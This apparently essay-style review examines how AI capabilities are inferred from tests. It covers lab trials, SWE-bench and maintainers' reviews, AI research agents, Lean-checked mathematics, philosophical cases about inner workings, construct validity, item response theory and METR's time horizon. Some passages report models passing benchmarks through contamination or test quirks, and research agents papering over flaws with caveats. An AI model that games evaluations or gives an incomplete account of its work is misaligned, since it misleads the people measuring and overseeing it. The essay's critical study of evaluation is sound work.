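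The trial measured how much models helped beginners, which depends on the beginners as well as the models. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Those who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video can show sterile technique or healthy cells better than text can.

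However, tacit knowledge does not explain all the failures. More than half of the participants who had only the internet managed to grow cells, a task expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer participants than expected succeeded in assembling DNA, a task for which the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A specialist could have found those mistakes by reading the models' answers.

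The trial does not show what newer models could do. Hong and colleagues note that later systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Better-trained users might also have got more out of the same models. But the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a novice working alone would have to obtain.

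### Code that passes its tests

A programmer contributes to an open-source project by proposing a change to its code, called a pull request (PR). The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. A language model can do all of the programmer's part, because the change is text.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, gives a model a real project's code and a description of a problem with it. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, grading software applies the model's change and runs two sets of automatic tests. One set should go from failing to passing if the change solves the problem, and the other, which passed before the change, should still pass.

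Human maintainers are much harder to satisfy than automatic tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, compares their decisions with test results. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

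The maintainers judged the changes by reading them, so whatever they objected to was visible in the code. Automatic tests check what the code does in particular cases, but not whether the next programmer will be able to understand it or whether it duplicates something already in the project. An experienced maintainer can see both by reading the code.

The models may have been able to write acceptable code despite the rejections. METR points out that a human developer would receive comments and revise the change, but these agents had no chance to do so. The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current models.

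### Research judged by people who had done it

Sakana's AI Scientist, an AI system, had one of three papers pass the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that peer review is too erratic to test whether an AI system can add to a scientific field. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

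Kirgis and colleagues instead took the main research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an AI agent, and asked the papers' authors to review what it produced. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not have memorised or looked up their findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has been given data unlike what it was built for. For each question the agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, web access and computing power for experiments.

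The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty software, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Eleven of the researchers' collaborators had made predictions about this, and nine of them expected errors that the agents could not resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. In the paper on tables of data, the agent found that a few possible warning signals did not work and concluded that no such signal inside the model would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

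The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts found. But these criticisms were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats when they needed to redesign the research. Recognising a weakness and knowing what to do about it seem to be separate research skills.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or scaffold caused the failures, but the team still plans to test newer models.

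### New mathematics that a program can check

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs, and a program called the kernel checks every step. The result does not depend on the knowledge of journals, authors and styles of argument that the physicists who rejected Clapham's paper relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that had no known solution as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced them. A model has one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The checking software accepts a proof only if it addresses the exact statement given and uses only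 permitted axioms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI systems tested, scored 3%, or about two problems.

Even two solutions are strong evidence of some mathematical skill, because a string of lucky guesses would almost never pass the check. They do not show that the model is reliable, but unreliability matters less in mathematics than in a laboratory, because a mathematician can use the checker to discard the failures and keep the rare success.

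A low score under these limits is also weak evidence of what other AI systems can do with other resources. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. An unreleased model had largely produced the manuscripts, which covered 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

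Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Human readers have to check the others, some of which contained mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make its reliability easier to judge.

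After a proof passes the check, specialists still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, as Bloom did for the problems that Epoch translated automatically. They also have to confirm that the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that Bloom did not know about.

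Checking that a proof is correct does not show where its ideas came from. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

Some of the October manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague would have put one of them "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Physicists saved a great deal of time by using similar signs to dismiss Clapham. Bad writing is no longer a reason to doubt that a result is correct if it has a proof in Lean. It still makes the result a smaller contribution, because other mathematicians cannot easily build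 on an argument they do not understand.

At least one AI result seems to have met this higher standard. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) also cites the result as evidence that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

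### Whether machines need settled rules

Collins and Thorne expect machines to contribute to hypernormal sciences, where agreement on methods is complete, because progress there takes only time and resources, not creativity or persuasion. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to policy-related sciences, such as the science of Covid lockdowns, which involves moral codes and predictions about whether people will obey. Their argument suggests that machines can contribute only where the rules are settled, though they do not quite claim this.

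Mathematics only partly fits this view. Mathematicians agree so fully on what counts as a proof that a program can check one, but they have no agreed method for finding proofs, and they had failed for decades to solve some of these problems. If solving such a problem takes creativity, then machines have contributed to a field that is not hypernormal in Collins and Thorne's sense. No result could count against their view if they replied that any problem a machine can solve must have been a set puzzle.

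Molecular biology, their own example of a hypernormal science, is also awkward because the models in Hong and colleagues' trial often got the details of DNA assembly wrong, even though it is a standard technique in that field. The field's settled rules were evidently not enough for the models of mid-2025 to get those details right consistently.

A reliable and easy way to check results may matter more than agreement about methods. AI agents have beaten human experts at tasks where a program can measure success, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did poorly when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a research question. Easy checking also helps developers improve their models, because they can automatically reward a model for correct answers many times over.

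The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI research. If checking is what matters, agents should improve once AI reviewers can reliably distinguish good papers from bad ones, even if the agents never take part in a research community. If Collins is right, AI reviewers will also lack the community's judgement, and agents trained to pass their review will keep producing papers that researchers reject. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers found many of the right faults, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

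A more direct test would use the subjects where Collins and Thorne expect machines to fail. Researchers who had finished a study of public behaviour in an epidemic could give its main question to an agent before publishing, and then judge the answer. A series of useful answers would be hard for Collins to explain, even if he accepted everything machines have done in mathematics.

### What only the work shows

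A written test can measure any part of a skill that an expert has managed to put into an answer key. In laboratory biology, that includes a good deal of troubleshooting. In programming and mathematics, the test can also consist of the work itself. How well someone handles samples or notices that cells look wrong can be observed only in the laboratory. But if a model controlled an automated laboratory, its written commands would be part of the work, and the success or failure of the experiments would be evidence of its skill.

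Judgement over a long project is also hard to test with short questions, even when the whole project is text. Kirgis and colleagues' agents proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those the human researchers had started with, and might have done well in a written test of research ideas. However, they gave up good ideas after a few small experiments. The finished papers contained signs of this, but the logs recorded when the agents abandoned each idea and on how little evidence. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do research should therefore set it a whole project and read the record of its work as well as the final paper.

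## Systems with the same outputs and different inner workings

An AI agent's logs and finished paper are both outputs, and a different kind of system could in principle produce the same ones. Asking for the sum of two three-digit numbers distinguishes a calculator that adds from one that only looks up two-digit sums. In harder cases, two systems would give the same answer to every question, and a difference would appear only if someone taught them something new or damaged them. Philosophers have used such cases to argue about intelligence and knowledge, and machine-learning researchers have recently built some.

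### A machine that stores every conversation

Because the Turing test relies on fallible judges, someone could instead define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything that anyone might type. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that a machine could have this capacity without being intelligent. By intelligence he means having any thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. His argument runs as follows:

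1. People can type only a limited amount in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A large team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.
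4. This machine would respond sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge typed.
5. The machine is not intelligent, because all it does is search a list. The programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.
6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Block supports it with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who knows this will stop treating Jones's brilliant moves as evidence of his intelligence. But a tester could expose Jones by giving him only one opponent, whereas no question asked within the hour would expose the machine.

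Block accepts that intelligent beings may work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds process information very differently, and thinks it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some inner processes, such as searching a list, are too simple to count as intelligence.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

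(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is greater than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical version, in which the team writes only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one coherent counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could ever build the machine. He compares the definition to one of life that implies paper clips are alive, which anyone could reject without having a better definition.

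This reply works against a definition, but it gives testers little to worry about. A real system that talks sensibly for an hour on whatever subjects the judge chooses cannot be searching a complete list, because it is too small to hold one. Block suggests, however, that a smaller store of conversations, combined with some simple tricks, might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. Testers can look for such tricks by asking unusual questions.

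Some AI researchers would add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block answers that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the opposite view, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine's behaviour would differ from a person's as soon as the hour was over, because it would have nothing left to say. Block points out that the programmers could store conversations of any length, even as long as a human life, and that people cannot talk for ever either. But each such machine still has a fixed limit, and a judge who kept talking past that limit would see the machine fail.

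### Plus and quus

Block's machine and an intelligent person could match on every question in the test. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, described a case in which two functions match only on the questions that someone has met so far. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, asks the reader to imagine a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "+" this person has always meant not plus but "quus", which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines as follows:

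- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

A person could correctly answer all 3,249 (57 × 57) addition questions about pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and every answer would fit both plus and quus. The question "68 + 57" distinguishes them, because plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. However, an answer of 125 does not rule out a function that matches plus up to 1,000 and then differs, because any finite set of answers fits infinitely many functions.

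Kripke's puzzle goes beyond arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), it challenges the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. Kripke finds a response in Wittgenstein that appeals to the community. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we judge that a woman means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do.

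A tester can set aside the question of meaning, because plus and quus are different capabilities and a test with a number above 56 will tell them apart. Nobody suspects an ordinary calculator of computing quus, because an engineer would have had to build in the cut-off at 57. There is more reason to suspect a neural network, because if it was trained only on sums of numbers below 57, its training data would fit quus as well as plus. Testing it on more numbers below 57 would not show which one it had learned.

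### A hundred sentences understood in two ways

Two people who understand the same sentences may rely on different rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which set of rules guides a speaker if several sets fit everything the speaker says. Gareth Evans answered with the example of a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, such as "is tall" or "is asleep". Each name can go with each predicate, so the language has 100 sentences.

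One speaker has learned 100 separate rules, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has ten rules for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them, or 21 in all. Both understand every sentence in the language, so no question about what a sentence means would distinguish them. They differ in what they learn or lose together:

| Event | Speaker with 100 rules | Speaker with 21 rules |
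|---|---|---|
| Someone explains one sentence that contains a new name | Understands 1 new sentence | Understands 10 new sentences |
| The speaker forgets one rule | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 sentences, or all 100 if it is the combining rule |

Suppose an injured speaker can no longer understand the ten sentences about one person but still understands the other 90. Forgetting one name would explain this. If the speaker had 100 separate rules and lost ten of them at random, the chance that all ten would concern the same name is about one in 1.7 trillion. But injuries don't remove rules at random, and if the brain stored the ten rules about each person side by side, one injury could remove them all. The pattern of loss is therefore good evidence of a shared rule but not proof.

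### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places Davies's account between two others. At one extreme, a program has explicit knowledge of a rule, stored in a database that it consults. At the other, a system's behavior only fits the rule, as with the speaker with 100 rules. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single component helps to cause all the outputs that the rule covers. This use of "tacit" is narrower than Polanyi's and does not depend on whether anyone can put the rule into words.

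Davies sets three conditions: the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, inputs with related meanings must be processed through the same inner cause, and those inputs must share a feature that triggers this cause. He doubted that neural networks could meet the last condition, because a network represents the word "coffee" with slightly different numbers in different contexts. Budding replies that the numbers only need to be similar. Language models convert words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, which could be enough to trigger the same process.

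Researchers can test whether a model's answers have a common cause by changing part of its network. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. If the answers have a common cause, one change should alter all of them, whereas if the model has memorised each answer separately, changing one will leave the others as they were. The change should not alter the model's answers about the Brandenburg Gate, because a change that affected every answer might only show that the researchers had damaged the network.

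Budding's main evidence is an experiment of this kind by Meng and colleagues (2022). They scrambled the numbers inside an early language model until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored them piece by piece to find which ones brought back the right answer. They then changed the model's parameters in those places to make it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits mostly carried over to other wordings and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding regards this as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

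Hase and colleagues (2023) weakened the case by repeating the work and finding that edits in other places succeeded about as often. An edit can evidently spread to many answers even if the method for locating the fact points somewhere else. The spread is therefore poor evidence that the edited place was the common cause of those answers before the edit, since the edit may have created a common cause where there was none. Budding suggests that a fact may be stored across several layers, which would also make it hard to locate.

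### Good predictions that transfer badly

The difference between Evans's two speakers would also show when they learned something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to neural networks. Its main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns, and Isaac Newton later found laws that explained those paths and solved many other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned something like Newton's laws.

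Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of the same general type as a language model to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

They then gave the network some further training to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, if m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them, the force F follows the rule

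F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

For our solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also gave it a larger training set from thousands of simulated systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions led to Newton's law every time.

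This comparison was a somewhat unfair test of the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true forces from each orbit they tested. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the network's predictions did not fit Newton's law. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that a planet's mass made no difference, which makes the network's failure there harder to attribute to missing information about mass.

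Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also attempted a small version of the task. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not identify the values as forces. The models had been trained on a great deal of writing about physics and might have done much better with that information.

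Vafa and colleagues found a clearer contrast in Othello, a two-player game played with black and white pieces on a 64-square board. They trained five types of neural network on the moves from 20 million games, then trained each one further to predict whether black or white had more pieces on the board. For comparison, they trained the same types of network on the second task alone.

| Network design | Top choice was a legal move | Right about who had more pieces, no earlier training | Right about who had more pieces, after training on games |
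|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Without earlier training, the RNN and the transformer did equally well on the new task. Earlier training on games raised the transformer's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the RNN's by only four, although both had learned to choose legal moves almost every time. The transformer had evidently learned more about the board that it could reuse, or was better able to reuse what it had learned. However, the RNN chose illegal moves about eight times as often, so a large enough test of legal moves would have found a difference between them.

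A network can predict legal moves without keeping track of the whole board, because two different boards may allow exactly the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Testing only the network's legal-move predictions would not have revealed these mistakes.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

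*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two very small networks whose outputs are effectively identical for every input, whereas the Othello networks nearly matched on one task. Each network takes the position of a point and returns a colour. Running it on every point draws a picture of a skull, and that picture is the network's entire output.

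Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred one of the networks. They chose the pictures they found interesting from sets of 15, and the software made new networks by varying the ones behind those pictures. Kumar and colleagues then gave a network with the same layout random parameters and trained it in the usual way until it drew the same skull.

Each unit inside a network also outputs a number for every point, so the researchers could draw each unit's output as a picture. In the bred network, the pictures became left-right symmetric in an early layer and stayed that way, and different units corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were a disorderly patchwork and did not become symmetric until the last layer.

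Changing one parameter at a time made the difference visible in the output. In the bred network, one parameter opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. The bred network resembles Evans's speaker with 21 rules, because it uses much of the same machinery for both sides of the face, while the trained network is closer to the speaker with 100 rules. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed each network at its best, but they also published the full set of changes.

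They argue that the bred network would be a much better starting point for learning to draw a new skull or face. This is plausible, but learning adjusts many parameters together to reduce an error, which is different from changing one parameter. A direct test would train both networks on a new face and count the steps each one needed.

Results from one picture are also weak evidence about language models, which learn from vast numbers of examples. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might represent their symmetry once, because that could be easier than storing each side separately. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen but think that more examples might instead produce more of the same disorder.

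### Whether a difference inside is a difference in capability

Both skull networks can draw the skull, so they share that capability. If one could learn to draw a smiling skull from ten examples and the other needed 10,000, they would differ in another capability, learning from few examples. That difference would show in their outputs only after further training. Similarly, Evans's speakers have the same command of their language today but differ in how easily they could extend it. Anyone who claims that two systems have the same capabilities should therefore specify whether that includes what they could do after more training.

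Damage can reveal differences between systems that had the same outputs, but not every difference bears on what the systems could do. Two calculators might run the same program on different chips, and a strong magnet might ruin one and spare the other. This would not show that they had differed in their ability to add. The speakers' losses are more informative because they follow the structure of the language, and so suggest how each speaker would handle new sentences.

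If two systems' outputs would still match after any further training, damage or change of task, the systems have the same capabilities. Any remaining difference would be in how they work, and no output could reveal it, even after such changes. Block's claim is compatible with this, because he grants that his machine can converse sensibly and denies only that it thinks. If he is right, thinking involves more than capability, and no test of what a system can do will settle whether it thinks.

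Studying inner workings also has practical uses. Someone who opens a calculator and finds only a table of two-digit sums can tell without testing it that it cannot add three-digit numbers. To correct a false statement that a model keeps making, developers need to know whether it has one cause or many. Davies's account is useful for both purposes, because a common cause helps to predict which answers will change together.

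Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine on all three attempts. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 got such questions right whatever the objects were. Its answers so far do not show whether it learned a single way of counting that works for everything or learned to count many more kinds of object separately. If it learned them separately, some unfamiliar kind of object should still cause mistakes, and a tester could keep looking for one. If the two possibilities would never lead to different answers, whatever the object and whatever later training GPT-4 received, then it could count in either case and only its method would be unknown.

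## How capabilities are inferred from test scores

Researchers usually test a model such as GPT-4 with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To infer a capability this way, they choose the tasks, grade the outputs, combine the grades into a score, and generalise from the score to what the model would do on other tasks.

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a simple example. Its makers wrote the problems and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the correct one. A developer whose model gets 95% of them right might claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but think it is less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning in general.

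Construct validity is how well a test score supports a claim about the capability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two traditional checks to language models. The first is convergent validity, which means that different tests of the same capability, such as mathematical reasoning, should give similar results. The second is discriminant validity, which means that those tests should agree with each other more than they agree with tests of something else. If models' mathematics scores correlated just as strongly with their French vocabulary scores, the mathematics test might only be measuring how large each model was.

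Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading academic conferences. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. When two reviewers read the same article, their judgements agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

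### Errors in choosing and grading tasks

The first step can fail because the tasks are a poor sample of the skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review took some of their tasks from whatever source was convenient.

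Training on the test questions, known as contamination, is another way the same step can fail. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because the models had seen the originals or something close to them. Honest developers can cause a milder version of the problem if they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, because they end up with methods that suit the benchmark better than the skill it is meant to measure.

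A model can also take a shortcut, as BERT did when it labeled conclusions as valid because they shared enough words with the premise. Multiple-choice questions make shortcuts easier. For example, a physics student can sometimes rule out three of four options because they have the wrong units, without solving the problem.

Contamination and shortcuts raise scores, while demands unrelated to the ability being tested lower them. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format, such as one that programs use to exchange data. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket gets no credit. Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately whether the model can follow the format, and letting it try again if only the format was wrong.

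Faulty grading can raise or lower a score. The automatic tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark passed many code changes that human maintainers would have refused to merge, and an audit found that the tests also rejected correct changes.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when software engineers selected 500 problems that they considered fair. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

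They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test would only run if the new code contained a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics program, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

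If nobody could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading model had already scored 80.9%. Models that seemed to lack a fifth of the skill might therefore have been close to the highest fair score. The engineers only audited problems that o3 had trouble with, so the other 362 probably contain fewer faults of this kind.

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1. Anyone who read only the finished code would have seen a correct answer and no sign of where it came from.

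OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models had memorized parts of the benchmark: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. This shows that their training data included part of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

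### Item response theory

A percentage score gives every question the same weight, including the broken ones. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In its two-parameter version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The simpler Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination.

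Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0.5, but one discriminates sharply (a = 2.5) and the other weakly (a = 0.5). A weaker model has an ability of 0 and a stronger one an ability of 1.

| Question | Weaker model's chance | Stronger model's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp (a = 2.5) | 22% | 78% |
| Weak (a = 0.5) | 44% | 56% |

Now suppose two new models each answer a different one of these questions correctly. Both score 50%, but IRT estimates ability as the value that makes a model's answers most probable, which is about 1.3 for the model that got the sharp question right and −0.3 for the one that got the weak question right. Two questions are far too few for a real estimate, but with hundreds of questions the same calculation gives less weight to those that barely separate strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many questions with low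 discrimination had wrong answers in the answer key, so IRT can also help find faulty questions.

The values of a (discrimination) and b (difficulty) describe how a question behaved with a particular group of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) examined MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Three of its mathematics subjects separated the models least, and difficulty estimates become unstable when discrimination is close to zero. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the same questions in several languages. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the correlation between questions' discrimination in one language and in another averaged only 0.10. The mathematics was the same in every language, so discrimination must depend heavily on something else, such as wording.

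A single number for ability also hides differences between models. Two models might have the same θ although one is better at geometry and the other at algebra. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses this by placing each model and question on a map, so that a model does better on the questions nearest to it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that success on one question may predict success on another even among models of equal ability, for example if both depend on the same theorem. A hundred such questions provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

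Item response theory (IRT) does not identify which ability its score θ measures. If some models had seen the questions in training, they would get more of them right and receive a higher θ. θ would then partly measure whether a model had seen the questions, even if the IRT curves fit the answers very well.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, but instead of estimating a task's difficulty from the models' results, it uses the time the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March post about its modelling assumptions:

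chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula can also be written as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1:

- On a 30-minute task, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%.
- On a two-hour task, its chance is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%.
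- On an eight-hour task, its chance is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. METR estimated h and β for each model from several attempts at each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the task,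 as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

The time-horizon method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks from its main analysis when this relationship was too weak. Even where the relationship holds, a few tasks can change the result substantially. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a time horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

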